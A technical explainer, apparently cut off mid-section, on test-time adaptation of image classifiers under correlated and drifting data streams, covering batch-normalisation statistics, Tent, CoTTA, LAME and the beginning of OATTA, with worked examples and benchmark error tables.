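# Test-time adaptation on correlated and gradually drifting data streams

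## Background: adapting a trained network while it is in use

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means updating a trained model during use, with unlabelled test inputs only and without the training data. It is used because a neural network that does well on data like its training set often makes many more errors once conditions change. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, trained an image classifier on clear-weather frames from KITTI, a collection recorded from a moving car, and then added artificial rain to the frames. The classifier got 7.4% of the clear frames wrong and 12.3% of the rainy ones.

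The carmaker could collect rainy pictures, pay people to label them and retrain the network, but the car is already on the road. A TTA method uses only the trained network and the pictures arriving from the camera. It has no labels, so it cannot measure its error, and it cannot go back to the clear-weather pictures to check what the network has forgotten. The network before adaptation is called the source model, and its error is the baseline that adaptation must beat.

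*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes test-time adaptation (TTA) from older ways of adjusting a network. Fine-tuning needs labels for the new data. Domain adaptation needs the labelled training data together with the new inputs. Test-time training adapts the network during use, but it also adds a second task to the original training. This task needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and the network continues to train on it using the test inputs. TTA in the strict sense leaves the original training unchanged and does not use the training data afterwards. The reasons are mostly practical. A company may ship a model without its data for privacy, bandwidth or profit, and a small device may lack the computing power to process the training set again. Some methods relax this restriction. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*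 (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists several that keep a few training examples or a numerical summary of the training set.

### Batch normalisation and its statistics

Many TTA methods act on one kind of layer. An image network turns a picture into a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place. A batch normalisation (BN) layer rescales every channel separately:

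BN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is one value in the channel, μ and σ² are a mean and a variance for that channel, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are the affine parameters, which the network learns in training. Suppose μ = 4, σ² = 4, γ = 2 and β = 0.5. A value of 6 lies one standard deviation above the mean, so the layer outputs 2 · 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

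The formula leaves open where μ and σ² come from, and there are three possibilities.

BN layers usually normalize with statistics from the training data. Each layer keeps a running average of the batch means and variances during training, and these averages stay fixed afterward. If rain then lowers every value in the channel by 3, a value that would have been 6 becomes 3, and the layer outputs −0.5 instead of the 2.5 that the later layers were trained to receive.

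A second option is to compute the mean and variance from the current test batch. The layer computes them over every position in every image, gets a mean of 1 and an unchanged variance of 4, and outputs 2.5 again. This requires no labels or learning, but it assumes that the mean shifted because of the rain and not because the batch contains mostly one class, an assumption that fails on correlated streams.

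The third is a running average over the test data, usually an exponential moving average (EMA):

new average = (1 − α) · old average + α · latest observation

With α = 0.05, an old mean of 4 and a new observation of 1 give 0.95 · 4 + 0.05 · 1 = 3.85. If the observations stay at 1, the average closes half of the gap in about 14 updates. With α = 0.01, this takes about 69 updates. A small α therefore smooths out odd batches but makes the average react late when the weather changes. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) uses 0.05, and Gong and colleagues use 0.01.

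### Learning from the network's own predictions

New statistics can be computed directly, but new values for γ and β have to be learned by minimising a loss. Without labels, that loss has to come from the network's own output.

A classifier ends by giving each class a raw score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for car, lorry and bus become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entropy of a prediction measures how undecided it is:

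H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over the classes c

The prediction above has an entropy of 0.83, using natural logarithms. The maximum for three classes is 1.10, which occurs when all three probabilities are equal. If the score for car rose from 2 to 4, its probability would be 0.94 and the entropy would fall to 0.27.

Entropy minimisation changes the network so that the entropy of its predictions falls. Wang and colleagues change only the affine parameters, which make up less than 1% of the network. They use entropy as a stand-in for error because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right. But the entropy formula doesn't include the true class, so a confident mistake scores as well as a confident correct answer. For a single image, the network can trivially minimise entropy by giving all the probability to whichever class already leads. Wang and colleagues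 try to prevent this by computing the loss over a batch of images, which all share the same parameters.

A cruder method is to train on a pseudo-label, which is the model's own predicted class used in place of the unknown true one. For the prediction above, the pseudo-label is "car", and the ordinary training loss against that label is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. Training then raises the probability of "car", which helps if the object is a car but does harm if it is a lorry. Some methods therefore accept pseudo-labels only above a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude this image.

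Both losses let the network grade its own work, so an early mistake can feed later ones. One way to slow this down is to keep two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a slow EMA of the student's. Say the teacher gives the three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cross-entropy loss between them,

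L = −Σ p_teacher(c) · log p_student(c)

is 0.89, and it reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the student agrees with the teacher exactly. After the student's update, the teacher moves by a very small step: if a certain weight is 0.500 in the teacher and 0.600 in the student, and the teacher keeps 99.9% of its old value, the new weight is 0.5001. A single bad batch can throw the student off while hardly touching the teacher. The price, as Maharana and colleagues note, is roughly double the memory. A teacher that goes wrong also passes its errors on.

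### Changes in appearance and changes in class frequency

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) differs between training and use, while p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image, stays the same. For example, rain changes how a car looks but not which class it belongs to. In label shift, p(y), how often each class occurs, changes, while p(x|y), how each class looks, stays the same. For example, when a car leaves a town centre for a motorway in dry weather, pedestrians might fall from 40 in every 100 images to 1, but their appearance doesn't change.

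Label shift is hard to distinguish from covariate shift using inputs alone, because it also changes p(x). The input distribution is a mixture of the class distributions, so when pedestrians become rarer, images of pedestrians make up a smaller share of the inputs. A method designed to undo covariate shift may then try to correct a change that needed no correction.

Correlated streams cause label shift in short bursts. The classes may be roughly balanced over a day's driving, while any one minute consists almost entirely of one or two. Gong and colleagues model this with a distribution that depends on time, P(x, y | t), instead of the single fixed P(x, y) assumed in earlier test-time adaptation papers.

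### Four kinds of stream

The streams researchers use to test TTA differ in whether conditions change over time and whether neighbouring samples resemble each other. Samples that are instead drawn separately from one distribution, as in a shuffled dataset, are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Yuan and colleagues set out the four combinations and name the one in which conditions change and neighbouring samples resemble each other.

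| Conditions | Neighbouring samples | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Independent | Fully TTA | Shuffled photographs, all in fog |
| Changing | Independent | Continual TTA | Shuffled photographs in fog, then shuffled photographs in snow |
| Fixed | Correlated | Non-i.i.d. TTA | Video of a drive in steady rain |
| Changing | Correlated | Practical TTA (PTTA) | Video of a drive that starts in sun and ends in rain |

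Yuan and colleagues argue that real deployments often belong in the last row. Besides the car, they give the example of a surveillance camera, which records few people during working hours and many afterward, while the light changes from day to night.

In the standard test for continual test-time adaptation (TTA), as Maharana and colleagues describe it, the data changes abruptly. One kind of image damage lasts for a fixed stretch (10,000 images on the smaller benchmarks), and then the next kind immediately replaces it. Weather and daylight, by contrast, usually change gradually. Maharana and colleagues also list test sets with gradual changes, including SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset from 2022 in which the weather and the time of day change continuously.

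### The corruption benchmarks

Nearly all the headline numbers in this field come from three sets of artificially damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the design. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and damaged them by computer in 15 ways:

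- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies each of 15 corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 versions in all. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C apply the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images in each of two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. TTA papers mostly use severity 5, the worst, so a full pass over all 15 corruptions in either CIFAR set covers 150,000 images.

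Hendrycks and Dietterich designed their score for fixed networks. For each corruption, they add up a network's errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. They then average the 15 ratios. TTA researchers report a simpler measure called the online classification error, which is the percentage of wrong predictions, counting each prediction as the network made it when the image arrived. The network usually predicts a batch before updating its weights, so the learning helps only later batches. If four equal batches have errors of 50%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the online error is 30%, even though the network ends the stream at 20%. Slow adaptation therefore raises the online error. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues' method had an error of 44.0% online and 42.3% when it could adapt to all the images before predicting them. Both figures are averages over all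 five severities, so they look better than later results at severity 5 alone.

Baselines also differ between papers. On CIFAR100-C at severity 5, Gong and colleagues start from a source model with an error of 66.6%, while Yuan and colleagues use a different network with an error of 46.4%. Comparisons are safest between methods that share a source model. Error also varies widely across the 15 corruptions, which an average doesn't show. On CIFAR10-C, the source model that Yuan and colleagues use misclassifies 9.3% of images under changed brightness and 72.3% under Gaussian noise.

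### Making a correlated stream out of a shuffled dataset

The photographs in these benchmarks have no natural order, so researchers who want a correlated stream must impose one. They commonly use the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of shares that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, δ, controls how even the shares are.

Gong and colleagues divide the stream into T time slots. For each class, they draw T shares from the distribution and divide that class's images among the slots in those proportions. Then they join the slots end to end. The table shows the kind of outcome to expect from a small and a large δ, using four slots and two classes, cars and pedestrians, with 100 images each.

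| Images in each slot | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small δ: cars | 85 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Small δ: pedestrians | 5 | 0 | 90 | 5 |
| Large δ: cars | 26 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Large δ: pedestrians | 24 | 27 | 25 | 24 |

With the small δ, the stream starts with a long run of cars, switches to pedestrians in the third slot and has a few cars again at the end. Any batch of 64 images from slot 1 contains at least 59 cars. With the large δ, every slot has nearly equal numbers of both classes, so the stream is close to a shuffled one if the images within each slot are in random order.

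When every slot has the same parameter δ, a share has a mean of 1/T and a standard deviation of √((T − 1) / (T² · (T · δ + 1))). For four slots (T = 4), the mean is 0.25. At δ = 10 the standard deviation is 0.07, so shares stay near a quarter. At δ = 0.1 it is 0.37, so most shares are close to zero and a few are very large. Gong and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both use 0.1 by default. ImageNet-C has only 50 images per class for each corruption, too few to spread over slots in this way, so Gong and colleagues sort it by class instead.

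The construction only partly reproduces a camera's stream. Neighbouring images share a class but show different cars in different places, while neighbouring video frames show the same car, road and light. However, it allows a clean comparison, because every image still occurs exactly once and only the order changes. A source model with fixed BN statistics processes each image separately, so the order doesn't affect it. The one that Gong and colleagues use has an error of 42.3% on CIFAR10-C whether the stream is shuffled or correlated. If an adapting network does worse on the correlated stream, the adaptation is therefore the cause.

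## 2020 to 2022: adapting to shuffled batches, and the failure on correlated ones

Three methods from this period became the usual baselines for later work on test-time adaptation (TTA). The simplest replaces the batch normalization (BN) statistics with those of the current test batch. Tent also trains the affine parameters, and CoTTA trains the whole network while guarding against changes in conditions. On shuffled CIFAR10-C, each method cuts the unadapted network's error by about half or more. When the same images arrive in runs of one class, each makes the network far less accurate than before adaptation.

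### Replacing the BN statistics

Deployed systems often process inputs in batches, because graphics processors handle hundreds of inputs together more cheaply than one at a time. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, pointed out that such a system briefly holds a small unlabelled sample of current conditions before it has to predict anything. Their method uses that sample and takes one changed line of code. Each BN layer ignores its stored mean and variance and computes new ones from the batch:

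μ = (1 / NHW) · Σ x

σ² = (1 / NHW) · Σ (x − μ)²

N is the number of images in the batch, H and W are the height and width of the channel's grid, and the sums run over every position in every image. With 64 images and an 8 × 8 grid, each mean comes from 4,096 values. The layer keeps its old γ and β, and nothing carries over to the next batch, so a bad batch cannot harm a later one.

To see why this helps, Nado and colleagues compared the values inside a small network on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Corruption pushed many values outside the range the later layers had received in training, and the new statistics brought them back into it.

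Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested almost the same method on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and mean corruption error (mCE), which is measured relative to AlexNet, fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. The adapted network needed about 8 images per batch to beat the source model, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found a similar improvement in ResNet-50's accuracy, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and reported large gains from as few as 32 images.

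For very small batches, Schneider and colleagues mix the old statistics with the new:

mean = N / (N + n) · training mean + n / (N + n) · test mean

They mix the variances in the same way. Here n is the number of test images, and the training statistics are weighted as if they came from N images. If N is 16 and n is 1, the test image has a weight of 1/17. Adapting with even one image lowered the mCE to 71.4%.

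The gains depend on the network and on the kind of shift. Schneider and colleagues found that they vanished for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The largest of these got slightly worse, with its mCE rising from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also saw weaker results on natural shifts than on artificial corruptions.

Nado and colleagues formally assume that the test images are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Schneider and colleagues fill each batch with images that share one corruption and one severity. They justify this with the example of an autonomous car in a sandstorm, where the weather stays the same over a continuous stream of images. But consecutive frames from such a car also show the same objects, and their test does not include this correlation.

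### Tent: training the affine parameters as well

Tent, which Wang and colleagues also published in June 2020, begins with the same replacement of statistics and adds a learning step. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. The network processes the batch, and every BN layer uses the batch's own mean and variance.
2. The network outputs its predictions, which count as final.
3. Tent computes the entropy of the predictions and its gradient with respect to each γ and β.
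4. One optimiser step changes γ and β so that the entropy falls. All other weights stay fixed.
5. The next batch meets the network with the new γ and β.

The effect of step 4 is easiest to see in the class scores. If z(c) is the score for class c and p(c) its probability, the gradient of the entropy H is

∂H/∂z(c) = −p(c) · (log p(c) + H)

In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.67 for car, 0.24 for lorry and 0.09 for bus. Lowering the entropy raises the car score in proportion to 0.28 and lowers each of the other two in proportion to 0.14. Tent therefore raises the score of whichever class already has the highest probability.

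Test-time adaptation worked well on shuffled corruption benchmarks. Wang and colleagues let each method adapt to the whole CIFAR100-C test set, at the highest severity, before predicting its labels. The source model had an error of 67.2%, new BN statistics lowered it to 42.6%, and Tent lowered it to 37.3%. On CIFAR10-C the corresponding errors were 40.8%, 17.3% and 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, Tent's online error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone.

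The restriction to γ and β matters because when Wang and colleagues trained every weight with the same loss, the network never improved on the source model. Tent also failed on one difficult shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Tent makes a model more confident in the answers it already prefers, which is of little use when most of them are wrong. The source model misclassified 71.3% of the photographs, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

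Wang and colleagues shuffled the test images and gave every method the same order. Their safeguard against the trivial solution needs batches that contain several classes, which shuffling provides.

### CoTTA: protecting the network while conditions change

Early tests of Tent reset to the source model before each corruption. A deployed system gets no signal when fog gives way to snow, so it has no obvious time to reset. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) therefore ran the methods through all 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting.

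On CIFAR100-C, Tent started well, with an error of 37.2% on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, but its error reached 90.4% on the last, JPEG compression. The source model and new BN statistics without any training both had an error of 41.2% on JPEG compression, so Tent's training over the stream caused the extra errors. But Tent still helped on ImageNet-C, where its error averaged 66.5% over ten orders of the corruptions, compared with 72.1% for new statistics alone.

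Maharana and colleagues describe two processes behind such declines. In error accumulation, training on wrong predictions produces more wrong predictions. In catastrophic forgetting, repeated updates erase what the source model knew. CoTTA, short for continual test-time adaptation, has measures against both. It keeps the source model, a teacher and a student, and does the following for each batch:

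1. The source model reports its confidence in each image. If this is high, the teacher's prediction for the plain image becomes the training target. If it is low, the target is the average of the teacher's predictions for 32 altered copies, with random changes such as flips, blur, noise and shifts in colour.
2. The student learns to match the target through the cross-entropy loss. All its weights can change.
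3. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.
4. Each weight in the student has a 1% chance of returning to its value in the source model.

The system outputs the teacher's prediction. Step 1 includes the confidence test because Wang, Fink and colleagues saw that altering images the network already recognised could make the predictions worse.

Step 4, random restoration, follows the formula

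W ← M · W₀ + (1 − M) · W

W is a weight in the student, W₀ is the same weight in the source model, and M is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. After 69 updates, a weight has about a 50% chance of having been reset to its source value at least once, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. With batches of 64, that is about 4,400 images, less than half of one corruption in the CIFAR sets. What the student learns, whether helpful or harmful, therefore fades unless later updates reinforce it.

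Wang, Fink and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR10-C. Tent without resets had an error of 20.7%. Using an averaged teacher gave 18.3%, adding averaging over altered copies gave 17.4%, and adding random restoration gave 16.2%. Restoration made almost no difference on the first corruption (24.5% against 24.3%), but on contrast, the twelfth, it lowered the error from 13.6% to 10.6%. This fits its purpose of limiting damage that builds up.

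CoTTA was also tested on a gradual stream, in which each corruption rises from severity 1 to 5 and returns to 1 before the next begins. The source model's error was 24.8%, low because many of the images are only mildly damaged. New BN statistics reduced the error to 13.7% and CoTTA reduced it to 10.4%, but Tent increased it to 30.7%. Tent did worse on these mild, gradual changes than on severe, abrupt ones. This may be partly because it makes more updates, since each corruption now passes through nine stages instead of one.

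CoTTA delays the decline but doesn't rule it out. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the CIFAR10-C sequence 100 times. Even with a very slow teacher (an averaging factor of 0.9999), CoTTA's accuracy eventually fell below that of IT, the method for which it was a baseline.

CoTTA addresses drift by allowing conditions to change at unknown times, but, as Gong and colleagues observed, it still assumes that samples within each condition are independent.

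### The same images in a different order

Gong and colleagues tested all three methods on both kinds of stream in 2022. They used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with batches of 64 images at severity 5. For the correlated streams they used their defaults, which are Dirichlet for the CIFAR sets and sorted by class for ImageNet-C. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, shuffled | CIFAR10-C, correlated | CIFAR100-C, shuffled | CIFAR100-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, correlated |
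|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Test-batch statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 40.3 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 44.3 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 97.0 |

On CIFAR10-C, CoTTA has less than half the source model's error when the stream is shuffled, but nearly twice its error when the same images arrive in a correlated order.

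The type of corruption matters little once the stream is correlated, according to the per-corruption results in Gong and colleagues' appendix. The source model's error on CIFAR10-C ranges from 8.5% for changed brightness to 75.3% for impulse noise, but with test-batch statistics on the correlated stream, the range is only 68.7% to 78.9%. Brightness is the clearest case because the source model already made few errors on it. Test-batch statistics had an error of 9.3% on those images when they were shuffled and 68.7% when they were correlated.

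The results were less bad on CIFAR100-C, where test-batch statistics and CoTTA lost nearly all of their gains but stayed slightly better than the source model. A likely reason is that 100 classes share the time slots instead of 10, so more classes fall into each slot and the batches are more mixed.

On the correlated ImageNet-C stream, Tent's errors equal those of test-batch statistics to the first decimal for all 15 corruptions. Tent's training step therefore had no visible effect, and the 96.9% error is evidence only about the statistics. On the shuffled stream, Tent's error is 76.5% in the appendix, not 76.0%.

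Gong and colleagues also varied the concentration parameter on CIFAR10-C. As it fell, the runs of one class became purer and most methods made more errors. The pattern was similar on real recordings, including driving images from KITTI. Of the existing methods they tested, only LAME, which corrects the predictions and leaves the network unchanged, beat the source model on all three correlated benchmarks.

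### Normalisation can erase the class

A channel that helps tell two classes apart might have values that average 3 for images of class A and −3 for images of class B, with a variance of 1 within each class. The later layers would have learned to associate positive normalised values with A and negative ones with B.

In a batch with equal numbers of A and B, the mean is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within the classes and 9 from the distance between each class and the mean. Normalisation divides by √10, or about 3.16, so A lands at about +0.95 and B at about −0.95, and the classes remain well apart.

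If the batch contains only A, the mean becomes 3 and the variance 1, so the layer shifts A's average to 0. A batch of only B has a mean of −3, and the layer shifts B's average to 0 as well. In both cases the later layers receive values with mean 0 and variance 1, and nothing in the channel shows which class produced them.

The damage starts before a batch contains only one class. The last column below assumes that values within each class are normally distributed and that the sign of the normalised value determines the predicted class.

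| Share of A in the batch | Batch mean | Batch variance | Average of A after normalising | Images of A on the wrong side of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 | +0.95 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.4 | 4.24 | +0.29 | 27% |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

A real network combines many channels, and few of them separate two classes this neatly. But every BN layer performs the same subtraction, so a class that fills the batch loses part of its signal at each layer.

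If a change in lighting raises every value in the channel by 3, a balanced batch will also have a mean of 3, and subtracting that mean corrects for the lighting. In a batch containing only class A in normal light, the same subtraction does damage, which Gong and colleagues call "over-whitening". Averaging over a batch should cancel differences between images that are unrelated to their class, but when all the images share a class, it also cancels the features they share because of it.

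Schneider and colleagues' mixture of old and new statistics would reduce this effect, although they meant it for small samples. Suppose the training statistics for the channel are a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, weighted equally with those of a batch of A alone. The mixed mean is 1.5 and the mixed variance 5.5, so A is normalized to +0.64 instead of 0. If the lighting really does change and lowers every value by 3, however, the mixture removes only half of the shift, and a balanced batch ends up with A at +0.47 and B at −1.42.

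Gong and colleagues' results for another baseline, ONDA (online domain adaptation), support the same conclusion. ONDA keeps an exponential moving average of the test statistics, so each normalisation draws on more than one batch. On the correlated streams, this reduced the error from 73.4% with single-batch statistics to 63.6% on CIFAR10-C, and from 65.0% to 49.6% on CIFAR100-C. On CIFAR10-C, however, ONDA was still far worse than the source model.

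### Entropy minimisation favours the class that fills the batch

The training signal also becomes biased. Suppose Tent could change only one offset per class, added to that class's score for every image. Changing the BN shift β similarly affects every image.

Suppose a batch contains a car, a lorry and a bus, each recognised with a probability of 0.67. The car image pushes the car offset up by 0.28 and the other two down by 0.14 each, and the lorry and bus images do the same for their own classes. Each offset therefore receives one push of +0.28 and two of −0.14, which cancel, so the loss favours no class overall. If all three images show cars, the pushes add up instead, and the car offset rises while the other two fall.

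A long run of cars can build up a lasting bias towards "car" in this way. Suppose the car offset has grown by 1.2 when a lorry appears. Before the offset grew, the lorry would have scored 1 for car, 2 for lorry and 0 for bus, but its scores are now 2.2, 2 and 0. The network answers "car" with probability 0.52, and the next update raises the car score further, even though the picture shows a lorry.

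This process can end in collapse, where the network predicts the same class, such as "car", for every image with full confidence. The entropy is then zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient is also zero, so minimizing the loss can't move the network back towards useful predictions. A network can also collapse on shuffled streams, but mixed batches slow this down because the updates from different classes partly cancel.

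Pseudo-labels have the same weakness, since a run of car images mostly produces the label "car" and each update then makes that label more likely. CoTTA's slow teacher and random restoration reduce the effect of any one run on the weights. But CoTTA still takes its batch normalisation statistics from the current batch, so the teacher's predictions are already poor before the student learns from them.

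The results table gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. Using test-batch statistics, which involves no training, raises the error on correlated CIFAR10-C from 42.3% to 73.4%. Tent's training adds another 3 points, close to the standard deviation of 2.7 points across its repeated runs. Normalisation therefore did nearly all the harm in this experiment, which is also how Gong and colleagues explain it. The harm from a biased training signal takes time to build up, so a short test may understate it. The sequence on which Tent reached an error of 90.4% shows how badly training can damage a network, even when the data are not deliberately grouped by class.

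### Larger batches and their cost

Both problems ease when a batch contains more classes, and the simplest way to include more is to wait for more images. If each class arrives in runs of 100 images, a batch of 64 includes images from one or two runs, while a batch of 512 includes images from six or seven. The larger batch's mean is closer to the mean over all classes, and the pushes on the class scores cancel more fully. When Gong and colleagues tried six batch sizes on correlated CIFAR10-C, most of the older methods recovered much of their accuracy as the batches grew.

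The batch size needed depends on the stream. In ImageNet-C sorted by class, with 50 images per class, a batch of 64 holds two or three of the 1,000 classes, while a shuffled batch of the same size holds about 62. The system would need roughly 3,000 images from the sorted stream to cover that many classes.

Gong and colleagues name two drawbacks, slower predictions and slower adaptation. A method that normalises with the current batch cannot make predictions until the batch is full. At ten frames a second, a batch of 64 delays the prediction for its first frame by 6.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 90 metres. A batch of 512 delays it by 51 seconds, or about 700 metres of travel.

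Larger batches also give a network that updates once per batch far fewer chances to adapt before the next corruption arrives. One corruption in the CIFAR sets has 10,000 images, which gives 156 full batches of 64 but only 19 of 512. When conditions change in the middle of a large batch, the BN statistics also mix data from before and after the change. A system can avoid waiting for a batch to fill by normalising each frame with statistics from earlier frames, but those statistics describe past conditions.

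## From 2022: correcting the predictions and leaving the network unchanged

*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAME (Laplacian Adjusted Maximum-likelihood Estimation), which adjusts only the network's output. Because LAME leaves the network unchanged, it can't spoil the normalisation or train the network towards one class. The network processes each batch with its stored BN statistics, and LAME then adjusts the class probabilities so that images with similar features receive similar labels. Similar images in a correlated stream usually share a label, so LAME can use the correlation that made Tent and CoTTA fail.

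### LAME: similar images should receive similar labels

For each image i in a batch, the network outputs a list of class probabilities qᵢ. LAME looks for corrected probabilities zᵢ that minimise

L = Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · (zᵢ · zⱼ)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ z(c) · log(z(c) / q(c)), which is zero when the corrected prediction equals the original and grows as the two differ more. In the second term, the dot product zᵢ · zⱼ is largest when the corrected predictions for both images put all their probability on the same class. The affinity wᵢⱼ weights this agreement. Boudiaf and colleagues set it to 1 if image i is among the k nearest neighbours of image j in the network's feature space, and 0 otherwise. They chose k from 1, 3 and 5, and two smoother similarity measures gave roughly the same accuracy.

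LAME starts from zᵢ = qᵢ and repeats one update until the values settle:

new zᵢ(c) = qᵢ(c) · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · zⱼ(c)) / (the same expression summed over all classes)

The update multiplies each image's original class probabilities by factors that are larger for the classes its neighbours are predicted to belong to. Differentiating the objective above would double the sum in the exponent, so the published update corresponds to a second term of half the size. If the affinity matrix is positive semi-definite, the second term is concave, so the objective never rises from one round to the next.

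For example, three images might all be neighbours of one another, with two possible classes, car and lorry. The network gives the images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of being a car, so it labels the third a lorry. For that image, the neighbours contribute 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 to car and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to lorry. The update multiplies 0.4 by e^1.7 to get 2.19, and 0.6 by e^0.3 to get 0.81. Dividing 2.19 by the total gives a new car probability of 0.73.

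| Probability of "car" | Original | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Image 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Image 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Further rounds bring the third image to about 0.81. LAME has then corrected a mistake if the image shows a car, but has made a correct prediction wrong if it shows a lorry that resembles the two cars.

### Why correlation helps and shuffling does not

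Whether LAME helps depends on how often an image's neighbours belong to its own class. In a batch from one long run of car images, nearly all of them do. If five neighbours are each predicted to be "car" with probability 1, LAME multiplies the image's own probability of "car" by e⁵, or about 148, which would overturn a 99% prediction for another class.

In a shuffled batch of 64 images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an image shares its class with at least one other image only about 6% of the time, so its nearest neighbours almost always belong to other classes. The neighbours' predicted classes also tend to differ from one another. If five neighbours are predicted with certainty to be in five different classes, LAME multiplies the score of each of those classes by only 2.72, too little to overturn a confident original prediction. LAME should therefore do slight harm on shuffled streams, and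 Gong and colleagues measured this effect with k = 5. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Source model | LAME, correlated | LAME, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 42.3 | 36.2 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR100-C | 66.6 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 86.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 |

Boudiaf and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests on four shuffled streams and three correlated ones. Two of the correlated streams came from video, with the frames of each clip kept together. The third was ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs, sorted by class. LAME improved accuracy by 6.7 points on average over the correlated streams and by up to 15 points on ImageNet-V2. On shuffled streams with balanced classes, it didn't improve accuracy and at worst reduced it by about 0.5 points.

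The other argument for LAME is that it has very little to tune. Methods that train the network need a learning rate, a momentum and a choice of layers, and a deployed system has no labels to choose them with. When Boudiaf and colleagues tuned Tent on one kind of stream and ran it on another, accuracy fell as much as 66 points below that of the unadapted network. They then fixed one setting per method for all seven test streams. LAME raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 52.1% to 55.7%, and Tent lowered it to 49.7%. With a different release of the same network and the same settings, LAME raised the average from 53.4% to 57.7%, and Tent lowered it to 28.5%. LAME also gained 3.5 points on a vision transformer, a type of network that normally has no BN layers, and it used about half as much time and memory as Tent.

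LAME still needs a batch, so it delays predictions as the earlier methods do. It also forgets each batch once it has labelled it.

### The source model must already be fairly good

Neighbours can correct an image's predicted class only if most of them are right. Suppose there are two classes and each of five neighbours is right independently with the same probability. The majority is right 84% of the time if that probability is 70%, but only 32% of the time if it is 40%, in which case following the majority lowers accuracy.

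Real errors are not independent, but Gong and colleagues' results for single corruptions on correlated CIFAR10-C follow the same course:

| Corruption | Source error (%) | LAME error (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8.5 | 3.6 | 58% |
| Snow | 22.0 | 12.4 | 44% |
| Frost | 33.0 | 22.4 | 32% |
| Defocus blur | 43.3 | 36.2 | 16% |
| Pixelation | 53.6 | 50.3 | 6% |
| Contrast | 66.1 | 65.1 | 2% |
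| Gaussian noise | 74.0 | 73.6 | 1% |

The average gain of 6.1 points thus comes mostly from corruptions that the network already handled tolerably well. The pattern is similar on shuffled streams, where LAME lowered the error from 33.0% to 30.5% on frost but raised it from 66.1% to 71.9% on contrast. On CIFAR100-C, where the source model misclassified 88.1% of the images with Gaussian noise, LAME slightly increased the error even when the stream was correlated.

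### OATTA: the order of the samples as evidence

LAME would give the same answers if someone rearranged the images within a batch, so it makes no use of which image came first. Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation (OATTA), which Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026) presented in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, uses exactly that. It treats the true classes as a chain in which each class depends on the one before, and keeps a matrix A whose entry in row i and column j estimates how often class j follows class i. For each new sample it does the following:

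1. It carries its last corrected prediction forward through the matrix to get an expectation, π = Aᵀ · p(previous).
2. The network outputs its own probabilities q for the sample.
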